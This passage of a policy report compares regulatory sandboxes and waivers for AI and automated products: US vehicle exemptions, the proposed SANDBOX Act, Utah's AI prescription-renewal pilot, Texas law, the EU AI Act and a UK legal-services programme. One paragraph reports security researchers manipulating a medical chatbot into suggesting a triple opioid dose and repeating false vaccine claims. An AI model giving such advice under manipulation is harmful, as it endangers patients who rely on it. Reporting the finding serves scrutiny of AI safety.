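- **A new safety feature:** the exemption would make it easier to develop or evaluate a feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- **Low emissions:** the exemption would make it easier to develop or evaluate a cleaner vehicle and would not "unreasonably lower" its safety.
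- **Overall safety:** the standard would keep off the market a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply.

Congress therefore required equal safety only for new safety features and for vehicles that are safe overall. It accepted some loss of safety for clean vehicles. The hardship ground contains no direct safety comparison, but only manufacturers that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can use it. A British drafter who wanted a real equivalence test would have to leave out the clean-vehicle and hardship grounds.

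The procedure is stricter than anything UK ministers have described so far. A manufacturer that applies on the basis of equal safety must submit a detailed analysis to show it. The Secretary must publish notice of the application, give the public an opportunity to comment, and publish the reasons for granting an exemption. Hardship exemptions can last for three years. Other exemptions last for at most two years and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in the country in any 12 months. To renew an exemption, a manufacturer must apply again and meet the same conditions. Each exempt vehicle must carry a permanent label that identifies every standard it does not have to meet. A hospital could easily do something similar by telling patients that software had read their scan and that no radiologist had looked at it.

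Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, won an exemption in July 2026 for a vehicle without a steering wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided that the vehicle was as safe as one that met the waived standards (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). Zoox can put up to 2,500 vehicles into service in each of the next two years but cannot sell them to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and NHTSA will adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles perform.

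The case also shows a limit of the equivalence test. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, was confident that the vehicle's systems exceeded the standards, but said the agency still wanted to make sure that the automated driving worked properly. Those standards cover equipment such as controls and were not written to measure how well a computer drives. A product can therefore be as safe as the waived rule required and still be dangerous in a way the rule never covered. The problem is smaller in radiology, because the rule that ministers would waive covers the task that the software takes over.

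### Equal to what?

The exact wording of an equivalence test can decide the result. Under the overall safety ground, the Secretary compares the exempt vehicle with vehicles that comply. The same test applied to X-rays would require the software to read scans about as well as a radiologist.

Another American law, on truck safety, uses a different comparison. Its text, published by OpenJurist, allows waivers of limited scope for up to three months if they are likely to achieve at least the level of safety "that would be obtained in the absence of the waiver". For X-rays, this wording would require the Secretary to take the waiting list into account, so software that was slightly less accurate than a radiologist might still pass if it reported scans a month earlier. This comparison seems fairer to patients, but it is easier to abuse. A government that trained too few radiologists could use the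 resulting queue to justify software that it would otherwise have rejected. Parliament could reduce this risk by making ministers publish both comparisons.

An average can also hide harm to particular groups. A car that is as safe "overall" may be worse in one respect and better in another, which may be a reasonable trade for the person inside it. But software that reads most chest X-rays better than a radiologist could do worse on children or people with a rare disease, who would get nothing in return for the extra risk. Which? wanted the Lab to look at how harm is distributed between different groups of consumers, and Responsible AI UK wanted it to measure fairness and bias. A good equivalence test would apply to each large group affected, although there will often be too few cases to be sure about small groups.

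The test is less circular than it sounds, because a hospital can collect some of the evidence a minister would need before allowing a trial, even though the trial is supposed to produce that evidence. The radiation rules already let software assist, so a hospital can run it alongside its radiologists and compare thousands of results without a waiver. It could also try the software on old scans where doctors know what happened to the patient. Neither method would show how staff behave once nobody checks every image, or how much time the hospital saves. The hospital would need a waiver to find that out, and by then there would be decent evidence about accuracy.

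US law also has a separate route for experiments. Section 30114 lets the Secretary exempt vehicles for research, demonstrations and a few similar purposes, on whatever terms the Secretary decides are necessary, and does not require them to be as safe as compliant vehicles. US law does require equal safety from most large manufacturers that want to put non-compliant cars on the market, with the exception for clean vehicles. A UK sandbox would often be closer to putting cars on the market than to running an experiment, because firms would serve real customers and patients.

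### Would anything be left to test?

The best argument against excluding all safety law from the waiver powers is that it would keep nearly all the uses ministers have advertised out of the sandbox. Safety rules restrict pavement robots, software that reads scans, and most medicines and medical devices. UK shipping law assumes that a master and crew are on board, according to the King's Speech notes, and at least some of the rules based on that assumption exist to prevent accidents.

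The other red lines would cause similar problems if ministers applied them literally. DSIT complains that financial advisers cannot lawfully recommend an investment without being able to explain why, which rules out many complex AI models. It cites research in which Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, gave better personal financial advice than human experts and cost much less. But the duty to explain is a consumer protection, and consumer protection was first on DSIT's list. With both safety and consumer law out of reach, the sandbox would mostly be useful for changing paperwork and procedural rules, as the schools power did when it let governors meet online. Changes of that kind would hardly justify a broad new power to suspend Acts of Parliament.

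The argument works against a total exclusion but not against an equivalence test, because a minister who can show that patients will be about as safe could still waive the protection. Committing to such a test would also be more honest than the 2025 promise, which DSIT could not keep while using radiology as an example. Absolute red lines could then be few and specific. For instance, Parliament might decide that no trial may remove the duty to have a professional justify each exposure to radiation, since software that only reads scans doesn't need that duty removed.

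Pavement robots would struggle to pass an equivalence test if ministers had to compare them with a pavement that has no robots. Robots would replace some vans and bicycles, but the benefit would go partly to people on the road, while wheelchair users and blind people would take on most of the new risk. If the government thinks cheaper deliveries justify that risk, it could ask Parliament to say so in the Act and limit the acceptable risk, much as Congress did for low-emission cars. MPs could then debate and amend the trade-off before any robot was licensed.

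## How do American laws waive rules for AI trials?

Zoox's exemption covers one kind of product and one set of standards. Since 2024, some American lawmakers have wanted a system closer to the British plan, in which a single office can arrange to waive many kinds of rules for AI. Utah and Texas already have such offices. In Congress, the best-known proposal comes from Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee.

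### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would give the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small White House office that advises the president, one year to set up a programme through which firms could have federal rules waived or modified for AI products. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill, S. 2750, on 10 September 2025.

The bill was still in the Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*, and there is no sign of a vote since. Unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Cruz will probably have to reintroduce it.

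In a hypothetical use of the programme, a firm sells cameras and software that check for cracked rails from a moving train. Federal regulations require qualified people to inspect the track at set intervals, and the firm wants a railway to carry out fewer of these inspections during a trial of the system.

The firm would apply to OSTP, name each rule it wanted lifted, describe the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweighed them. The benefits listed in the bill include jobs, economic opportunities, gains for consumers and the firm's own efficiency, and one of them is enough. OSTP could help the firm find rules that might qualify for a waiver. Its Director could also apply without a request from a firm, and firms could then sign up to the resulting waiver.

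Within 14 days OSTP would send the application to each agency whose rules the applicant wanted waived, in this case the Federal Railroad Administration. The agency would have to consult industry and technical experts, but not the public or the railway unions. It would have 90 days to decide and could ask for one extension of 30 days. If it did not answer in time, the Director would presume it had no objection.

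Refusing a waiver would take the agency more work than approving one, because it would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm was, and why it could not approve part of the application or have the firm reduce the risk. The firm could then appeal to OSTP. The Director would have 60 days to decide whether the firm had dealt with the agency's concerns, and could approve the waiver over the agency's objection. The bill gives the agency no right to reply to the appeal. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that OSTP could apply for a waiver itself, appeal if it was refused, and then decide its own appeal.

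One provision might still protect the agency. A waiver, even one granted on appeal, takes effect only when the firm has a written agreement with the Director "and the head of the agency". Read literally, this would let the head of the railway agency block a waiver by refusing to sign. Cruz probably did not intend this, since it would make the appeal pointless. An agency head whom the president can dismiss would also find it hard to defy the White House.

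A waiver would last two years. The firm could renew it four times, for ten years in all, and the Director would have to approve each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the firm had broken its agreement and not fixed the breach. The agency would have no say in renewals. The programme would end 12 years after OSTP set it up.

The rules on ending a waiver early are weak. The Director could revoke it only if the firm broke the agreement and did not correct the problem within 30 days, or longer if the Director allowed. If the cameras kept missing cracks while the firm kept to the agreement, the bill would provide no power to stop the trial on that ground. The railway agency could use its statutory emergency powers instead, but not every agency has such powers.

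### Regulations but not statutes

A waiver could cover almost any federal agency's rules and related guidance, including rules that Congress had expressly ordered the agency to make. It could not cover an Act of Congress or a state law, or remove a consumer's existing right to sue for actual damages or seek a court order.

On paper this is much narrower than a Henry VIII power, because the office could not suspend a statute. The difference is smaller in practice, since Congress often writes a general duty into a statute and leaves the detail to an agency. For example, the federal safety standards for cars are regulations, so a carmaker could apparently ask OSTP to waive them under a test that weighs benefits against risks. It might then avoid both the limit of 2,500 vehicles and the finding of equal safety that Congress attached to the existing exemption. The bill does not rule this out,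 though a court might well object to a general programme being used to get around a specific law.

The bill's definitions of risk also leave gaps. It defines a "health and safety risk" as one "likely to cause" death, bodily harm or a substantial adverse effect on health. Track-inspection software that misses one dangerous crack in a million inspections is unlikely to hurt anyone on a given day, but a resulting derailment could kill dozens of people. On a strict reading, the software would pose no "health and safety risk" for the agency to weigh.

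Economic damage means "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so losses from a bad loan or a foolish investment might not count. The definitions include unfair and deceptive trade practices but do not mention discrimination or privacy. Firms would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, but for injuries the duty covers only harm to "a consumer", which excludes track workers and pedestrians hit by delivery robots.

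### The arguments for and against the bill

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz argues that developers could experiment "while still preserving accountability" and that lawmakers would learn how to keep regulation up to date. He cites Utah, which opened a sandbox for all industries in 2021, after an earlier one for legal services. The chip designer Arm, quoted in the committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*, expects a transparent process to reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation. In *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, the law firm Steptoe describes the scheme as a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion and thinks it could be a powerful tool for heavily regulated industries.

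This argument has some merit. American agencies already decide informally not to enforce some rules, and a signed agreement with known terms is better for the firm, and probably for the public, than an informal decision. A firm whose product falls under several agencies could also apply in one place.

The text partly supports the claim about accountability. Firms would have to tell consumers that the product was on trial and might not work as intended, keep records, and send OSTP three reports during each initial two-year waiver. OSTP would report to Congress each year on who had received waivers, how many consumers they affected and what harm they had done. The text gives less support to Arm's word "transparent", because OSTP would have to publish a waiver in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, only if the Director had applied for it. The public would learn of the others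 from the firms' websites or the annual report.

Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner made the most recent case against the bill in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, on 22 September 2026. They argue that the bill uses innovation as a pretext and creates "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

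Eligibility is broad. A product, business model or production method qualifies if it uses AI "in whole or in part". A chemical plant that used AI to plan its maintenance could apply for a waiver, although it would have to connect it to testing the AI.

The best evidence that the bill is a Trojan horse for wider deregulation is a provision that has little to do with trials. Each year the Director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, which Congress could consider under a fast-track procedure, with two hours of debate and no amendments in the House. The list is supposed to be based on what firms did safely while the rules were waived. But the Director must also include any rule that they think Congress should repeal "for any reason". That phrase could let the Director use the list to seek the repeal of regulations that no trial had tested.

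These permanent changes would still require an Act of Congress, passed by both Houses and normally signed by the president. Senators could not filibuster the motion to begin debate, though the bill does not seem to limit debate after that. By requiring an Act, Cruz's bill is more cautious than the plans of UK ministers, who want to make trial changes permanent by delegated legislation.

The word "unprecedented" is partly right. Congress has long let agencies waive particular rules, as it did for cars and trucks. But a White House office with no responsibility for a safety rule could lift it after the responsible agency had refused, which looks new.

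The bill could suspend regulations made under labour and civil rights statutes, but not the statutes themselves. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, therefore overstates its case when it writes that the bill could arguably apply to any law that covers an AI company, including labour and civil rights laws. The union is right that ten years is far longer than a pilot should need.

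In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform worries that OSTP could grant exemptions to individual businesses as political favours. The bill contains little to prevent this. A Director who approved one firm's appeal and rejected its rival's would have to give written reasons, but would judge both by the same loose standard, whether the firm had dealt with the agency's concerns.

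Some of the doubts come from people who do not favour more regulation. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) supports sandboxes but argues that the United States needs better-designed ones.

### Approval by silence

If an agency does not respond to an application under the SANDBOX Act, the OSTP Director must presume that the agency does not object and then "may proceed". OSTP could still turn the application down, but it has a mission to promote AI and would have no expert advice against the waiver.

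A missed deadline would also weaken the conditions on the firm. The written agreement must contain terms to reduce the risks that the agency identified in its decision, and the warning to consumers draws on the same decision, but an agency that missed the deadline would have identified no risks. If the railway agency missed it because it was short of inspectors, the firm might face fewer conditions than if an expert had read its application and approved it. OSTP could add terms of its own, but the bill does not require it to.

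The American Prospect has warned that firms could make delays more likely by applying in large numbers. The bill gives agencies no money for the extra work.

A deadline is still reasonable, because without one an agency can block an application by ignoring it. But Congress could count an unanswered application as refused and let the firm challenge the refusal in court. Firms would get an answer by a fixed date, and the safety rule would remain in force until someone decided to lift it.

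Other bills in Congress use the same idea or a stronger version of it. Senator Mike Rounds has reintroduced a bill on AI in financial services that would give regulators 90 days to decide. Approval would be automatic if they missed the deadline, according to PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services*. A related bill, S. 2528 (text on Congress.wiki), allows 120 days and provides for joint approval by a firm's main regulator and any other financial agency that issued or enforces the rule. Patrick Woodall of Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, calls such bills a rubber stamp and complains in *Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026) that companies would "pick their own deregulation".

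Senate Republicans included a version of the idea, called "AI innovation labs", in a new text of the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, on 22 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text*, 2026). Nine days later, 78 organisations objected in a letter that the labs would let financial firms use AI without supervision or enforcement (Americans for Financial Reform, *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill*, 2026). On 15 September the Senate refused, by 49 votes to 50, to take up the bill (EconoTimes, 2026). The dispute was mostly about cryptocurrency, so the vote is little evidence of what senators think of AI waivers.

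In March 2026, Senator Mike Lee of Utah proposed a sandbox for products of every kind. According to Congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act* (2026), the White House office that reviews regulations would run it, and people could challenge waivers in court only by arguing that an agency had not followed the Act.

### Utah's agreements

Utah has gone further than Congress and is already using waivers. A 2024 state law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the Department of Commerce. The office studies selected topics, talks to firms and advises the legislature. As part of this work, it can offer a firm a regulatory mitigation agreement, which can reduce fines, give the firm time to correct a breach before it faces a penalty, or waive a state requirement for the length of the trial.

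The agreement is between the firm, the office and the relevant state agencies, so the office cannot waive a rule without the agency that enforces it. The law does not treat an agency's silence as consent. The firm must show that it has the necessary skills and money, that the possible benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, that it can monitor those risks, and that the test is suitably small. The agreement must set limits, such as on the number of users or the area, and any rule it does not mention still applies. Under the 2024 law, a trial lasted 12 months with one possible extension of 12 more, and the office could remove a firm at any time.

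The first agreement, in late 2024, was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Such a chatbot risks breaking the rules against practising therapy without a licence. The relief was modest and mainly gave the firm a chance to correct a violation before the state punished it. In 2025 the legislature passed a law on mental health chatbots that, among other things, restricts the sale of users' data. This is how a sandbox is supposed to work. The office looked closely at one product, and the state then made rules for all such products, without having to suspend much law.

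### An AI that renews prescriptions

The agreement with Doctronic, a start-up with a medical chatbot, was announced in January 2026 and goes much further. The pilot lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for patients in Utah. A patient who needs more of a blood pressure drug, for example, answers questions about their health, and the software checks the existing prescription and decides whether to renew it. If approved, the renewal goes to the pharmacy. The charge at launch was $4.

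Utah normally lets only a licensed practitioner, such as a doctor or nurse practitioner, authorise a prescription. The state agreed to waive that requirement for a pilot so that software could make the decision instead. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first state to allow this.

Several checks replace the prescriber:

- The AI can only renew a drug that a human has already prescribed. It cannot start a new treatment.
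- The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and leaves out opioids and other painkillers with a risk of abuse, ADHD drugs and injections.
- Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can act alone in that class.
- The software is supposed to pass doubtful cases to a doctor.
- Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions.

The third check is the most useful because it comes before the drugs reach the patient and the AI must pass it separately for each class. But 250 cases are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of finding none in the first 250. Doctors would need to keep checking a sample of renewals long after that.

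A fair comparison also has to include how people renew prescriptions now. A busy clinic may renew a drug without anyone speaking to the patient, so questions about side effects could be an improvement. A patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking the drug, which is also dangerous if the drug treats high blood pressure or diabetes. In *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil 2026), the physician Yusuf Yeşil presents the pilot as a response to severe shortages of clinicians.

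The best-known accuracy figure predates the pilot. Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. This suggests that the software usually follows normal practice. But urgent care patients arrive with new complaints, while the main danger in renewing a prescription is that something has changed since the first one, such as failing kidneys or a second drug that reacts with the first. The figure also implies that the AI and the doctors disagreed in four cases, and one harmful disagreement could outweigh hundreds of matches. No independent evaluation of patient outcomes in the pilot seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

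Security researchers at the firm Mindgard found a different weakness in March 2026, when they manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into suggesting three times the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin and repeating false claims about vaccines. The same trick could not have produced that prescription in the Utah pilot, which excludes opioids. The fixed list of drugs is worth having because it still protects patients when somebody fools the software.

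Doctors have been the main critics. When the pilot launched, the American Medical Association warned that leaving physicians out put patients at risk. Utah's medical licensing board, whose members include practising doctors, then asked for the pilot to stop, as Constantin reported in July 2026. The board reportedly learned of the pilot only after the state had approved it. Based on Yesil's account, the pilot appeared to be still running in October.

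The board's doctors knew the most about prescribing, but they had no vote on the pilot. The board could not stop it because it mainly advises the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing rules. The law requires the safety agency, in this case the division, to take part. But the division and the AI office, which sponsored the trial, are both in the Department of Commerce and answered to the same person.

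Utah could waive only its own law. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore relies on both a formal state waiver and the FDA's choice not to intervene, which a later commissioner could reverse.

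The SANDBOX Act would not fully solve this problem for Doctronic. OSTP could waive the FDA's regulations, but not the federal drug statute, which contains the requirement for a licensed practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a separate House bill introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber if a state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the product.

In spring 2026 Utah made a similar agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatric company, to renew prescriptions for some lower-risk psychiatric drugs. The office extended the idea to more vulnerable patients within months of the first pilot, before anyone could have known much about its results.

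### What Texas will not waive

Texas created its sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the programme with advice from a new AI council. A firm can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or other authorisation it would normally need. The department can extend the test for good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish the firm for breaking a law the programme has waived.

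The same Act contains a chapter of duties and prohibitions for AI, most of which can never be waived in the sandbox. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system intended to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The chapter also bans AI built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to produce child sexual abuse material. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring or use biometric data in some ways. Health care providers must normally tell patients when they use AI in their treatment.

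These red lines are firm, but they mostly cover intentional harm. A company that sells a careless diagnostic tool doesn't intend to hurt anybody, so the ban on encouraging self-harm is irrelevant to it. The ordinary safety laws that would apply to it, such as medical licensing rules, are not on the list, and the programme can waive them. The most relevant red line for a trial like Utah's is the duty to tell patients about AI, which lets them refuse if they have another doctor to go to but doesn't make the software safer.

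Texas relies on its agencies for that protection. A firm needs approval from the department and from every applicable agency before starting a trial. If the medical board refuses to lift a licensing rule, the department cannot override it, and an application the board has not answered is not approved. Firms must also report every quarter on performance, risks and feedback from the people affected.

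No test has had time to run its full 36 months, so it is too early to know how often agencies will use this power. The agencies could face pressure from a governor who wants to attract AI companies, as Utah's officials might.

### Who can refuse a waiver

| | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree at the start | The agency, or OSTP on appeal | The AI office and the relevant agencies | The department and every applicable agency |
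| If the agency does not answer | OSTP presumes no objection | No agreement | No approval |
| If the agency refuses | OSTP can overrule it | No agreement | No approval |
| Longest trial | Ten years, with renewals | Two years under the 2024 law | Three years, longer for good cause |
| Who can end it early | OSTP, if the firm breaks its agreement | The AI office, at any time | The department; agencies can only recommend removal |

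Texas gives safety agencies the clearest veto. An agency can refuse a waiver, nobody in the programme can overrule it, and its delay does not count as approval. Utah's law gives agencies almost as clear a veto, but the Doctronic pilot shows that a veto does little to protect people if the agency holding it has the same boss as the trial's sponsor. The SANDBOX Act lets agencies object before a deadline. An agency's only possible veto under the Act is for its head to refuse to sign the agreement, and that power looks like a drafting accident.

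Even in Texas, agencies can veto a trial only before it starts. If a medical board approved a trial and later saw patients being harmed, it could only recommend that the department remove the firm. An agency is likely to know much more about a product six months into a trial than when it approved the trial, so a power to withdraw consent would be at least as useful as the power to refuse it.

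## Can regulators support trials without suspending safety duties?

The American schemes are based on the assumption that a firm often needs relief from a rule before it can test its product. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly departs from that assumption. It requires every member state to provide an AI sandbox, but firms that join must still obey the law. Two British programmes, for legal services and for medical devices, follow the same approach.

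### How an EU sandbox works

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Before selling such a system, its maker must control its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it.

Software that ranks emergency calls, so that dispatchers send ambulances to the most urgent first, is also high-risk. A start-up that wanted to develop such software would apply to its national sandbox and agree a plan with the authority for what it would test and how. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for telecoms and energy, explains that firms can develop, train and test a system in a sandbox for a limited period before it goes on the market. Officials tell the firm what the Act requires and help it look for risks to health,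 safety and fundamental rights.

At the end of the trial, the firm gets an exit report. The bodies that later check the product must count the report in the product's favour, which may speed up their work, but the report is not an approval. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025) describes draft rules under which the report would not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, a maker's formal statement that its product meets the Act's requirements. Small firms would take part for free, while authorities could recover their costs from larger ones.

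The firm must deal with any significant risk that emerges. If it cannot, the authority may suspend the test or end it permanently, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains. Under Senator Cruz's bill, by contrast, danger alone would not be a reason to revoke a waiver.

### Relief from fines

The start-up does get one concession, which is protection from fines. Under the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, authorities may not fine a firm for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Most breaches otherwise carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The concession can also cover fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law helped to supervise the trial and gave guidance on complying with it.

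This amounts to a limited promise not to enforce the law, but the EU's legislators made the promise themselves, whereas British officials who ignore pavement robots have no such authority. The legal duty remains, and the authority can still stop the trial. The firm also stays liable for damage to other people. If its software ranked a heart attack patient last, the firm could owe the patient compensation even if it had followed the plan.

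The Act does relax one rule. EU data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose, but Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse it to develop AI in areas of substantial public interest, including public health and transport safety. The start-up might train its software on recordings of old emergency calls. It would have to show that anonymous or artificial data would not be good enough, keep the recordings in an isolated system, make no decisions about the callers and delete everything afterwards. This is a kind of waiver, but the legislators chose the rule and wrote the conditions, and officials cannot extend it to other laws.

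### Testing on the public

A firm can also test many high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. Article 60 sets the terms, which include the following:

- The authority that polices the market must approve a testing plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the firm may go ahead, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- People must give informed consent beforehand, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Article 61 lists what the firm must tell them.
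- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system decides.
- The firm must protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.
- The test can last six months, with one extension of six more.
- The firm must report serious incidents and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

Automatic approval of unanswered applications is less worrying here than in the SANDBOX Act, because it lets a firm run a test under these conditions without lifting any of them.

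The consent rule is strict enough to exclude some products. A man having a heart attack cannot read an information sheet before he calls an ambulance, so the start-up could not let its software rank live calls under Article 60. The condition about reversing decisions would also be difficult to meet, because a dispatcher can overrule a ranking but cannot undo the delay if she notices the mistake ten minutes later. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test does not harm the people involved.

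Inside a sandbox, however, Article 58 lets the authority and the firm agree the safeguards for real-world testing, and the Act does not repeat the consent rule there. The start-up might therefore get permission to use live calls if, for example, an experienced dispatcher also listened to every one. Supervision partly makes up for the missing consent, but the caller depends on officials asking for good safeguards, as a patient would in a British sandbox. Unlike in Britain, the officials could not excuse the firm from the rest of the law.

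The 2026 amendments widened the rules on real-world testing from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026).

### A slow start

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a sandbox running. Only one of the 27 had done so by May 2026, when negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July (Cooley (2026)). The deadline is now 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, may also set up a sandbox for the whole EU, according to a European Parliament summary.

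The same law postponed the duties on high-risk systems for everybody. Until those duties apply, a promise not to fine firms for breaking them does little for them, so start-ups have less reason to join a sandbox. The postponement also gives much broader relief than a waiver for a few supervised firms, because companies get it without accepting supervision of their products in return.

There is therefore very little evidence yet about how well these sandboxes work. Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, expects member states to struggle to build the necessary capacity and warns that national sandboxes could interpret the Act differently. If Spain's officials accepted a looser form of human oversight than Germany's, firms would have a reason to apply in Spain, and the Act's protections would weaken even though nobody had waived them.

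Industry groups disagree about whether support is enough. Justo Hidalgo, who leads work on AI at the Spanish digital business association Adigital, argues for a common European system that improves support without relaxing the rules (Hidalgo (2026), in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*). The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, wants regulators to also use "proportionate enforcement discretion" where appropriate (CIPL (2025)) and to publish exit reports or summaries. Publishing them would be useful because, under the AI Act, the public can read an exit report only if both the firm and the authority agree.

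### The EU's turn towards exemptions

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes, alongside a bill to help innovative companies. Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026) reprints the press release, in which the Commission promised a common framework for sandboxes in areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The AI Act's sandboxes would continue under their own rules.

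EU member states agreed the text on 4 December. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that firms in a sandbox can receive "temporary exemptions or regulatory flexibility from specific legal requirements". Governments should set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover liability for harm and how a product reaches the market after the test. They should also have procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm.

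The Council has thus accepted that a sandbox may suspend the law, which the AI Act's sandboxes almost never do. But the text is a recommendation, so it does not bind anyone or give any authority a new power. A national government can waive only its own laws, and only if its constitution and parliament allow it, so it cannot use the recommendation to excuse a firm from the AI Act or EU product safety rules. A city that wanted to try delivery robots might get relief from national traffic law, but the robots would still have to meet the EU's safety rules for machines.

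Some governments did not need encouragement to allow legal experiments. Since 2003, France's constitution has allowed laws to include experimental provisions limited in purpose and duration. German passenger transport law lets authorities approve exceptions to its rules for a few years to test new kinds of service. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, the legal scholar Nikita Divissenko (2026) calls the recommendation "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification", although it looks like a modest exercise in coordination. This seems fair. The recommendation's main effect will probably be to make exemptions more respectable and encourage countries that lack them to pass their own laws.

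The safeguards look thin. The Council's statement, as reported, mentions neither a test of equal safety nor any laws that must still apply in a sandbox. National parliaments would have to add both.

The reform of EU medicines law goes further, because it would allow departures from binding EU safety rules. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes sandboxes for medicines whose scientific or technical characteristics prevent firms from developing them under the existing rules. The European Medicines Agency and national regulators would write a plan explaining the reasons for each departure and what they hoped to learn. The Commission would then establish the sandbox for a limited period by an implementing act, which is roughly the EU's equivalent of delegated legislation. Regulators would review the sandbox at least once a year. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform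 in late November 2026, and an agency official had said the first examples could come before the end of the year.

This is closer to the power that UK ministers want, but it covers one industry with an experienced regulator. A product must also need the exemption for technical reasons, so a company that merely finds the rules expensive would not qualify. The EU is therefore moving towards waivers one sector at a time and has not given anyone a general power to lift safety law for AI.

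### Advice for law firms

While ministers prepare the Regulating for Growth Bill, the UK government has opened a version of the AI Growth Lab that needs no new law. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, a government announcement of 8 June 2026, named legal services as the first sector. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Legal Services Board and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, jointly answer firms' questions. Legal requirements "will remain the same", and taking part does not count as approval. Applications opened on 3 August, according to *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026), so there are no results yet.

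Legal services suit this approach because the law restricts few activities. In England and Wales, only authorised people may carry out reserved activities such as conducting litigation, but anyone can give general legal advice, and so can a chatbot. Regulators can also allow AI in reserved activities. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts, with named solicitors accountable for its work.

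Firms are more likely to have to deal with several regulators at once. For example, a conveyancing firm that wants to use AI to check the documents for house sales has to know how closely a conveyancer must check the output, whether it may send clients' documents to the model's supplier, and who must tell the client. No single regulator can answer all three questions, so a joint reply could save the firm weeks.

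The firms quoted in the announcement wanted this kind of help. Rafie Faruq of Genie AI praised "clear, joined up regulatory support", and Tony Randle of the law firm Shoosmiths welcomed more coordinated guidance. Sue Bence of Farringdon, a self-described AI-native law firm, said that the best opportunities are often "at the edges of existing regulatory frameworks". These supportive quotations are weak evidence about the whole sector because they come from a press release, and a company whose product was illegal would have had no reason to appear in it.

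The Lab is also meant to find unintended barriers in the regulators' own rules. Regulators can usually change those rules without ministers or Parliament. The Legal Services Board, which must approve most of the legal regulators' rule changes, is already involved in the Lab.

### Testing medical AI in the Airlock

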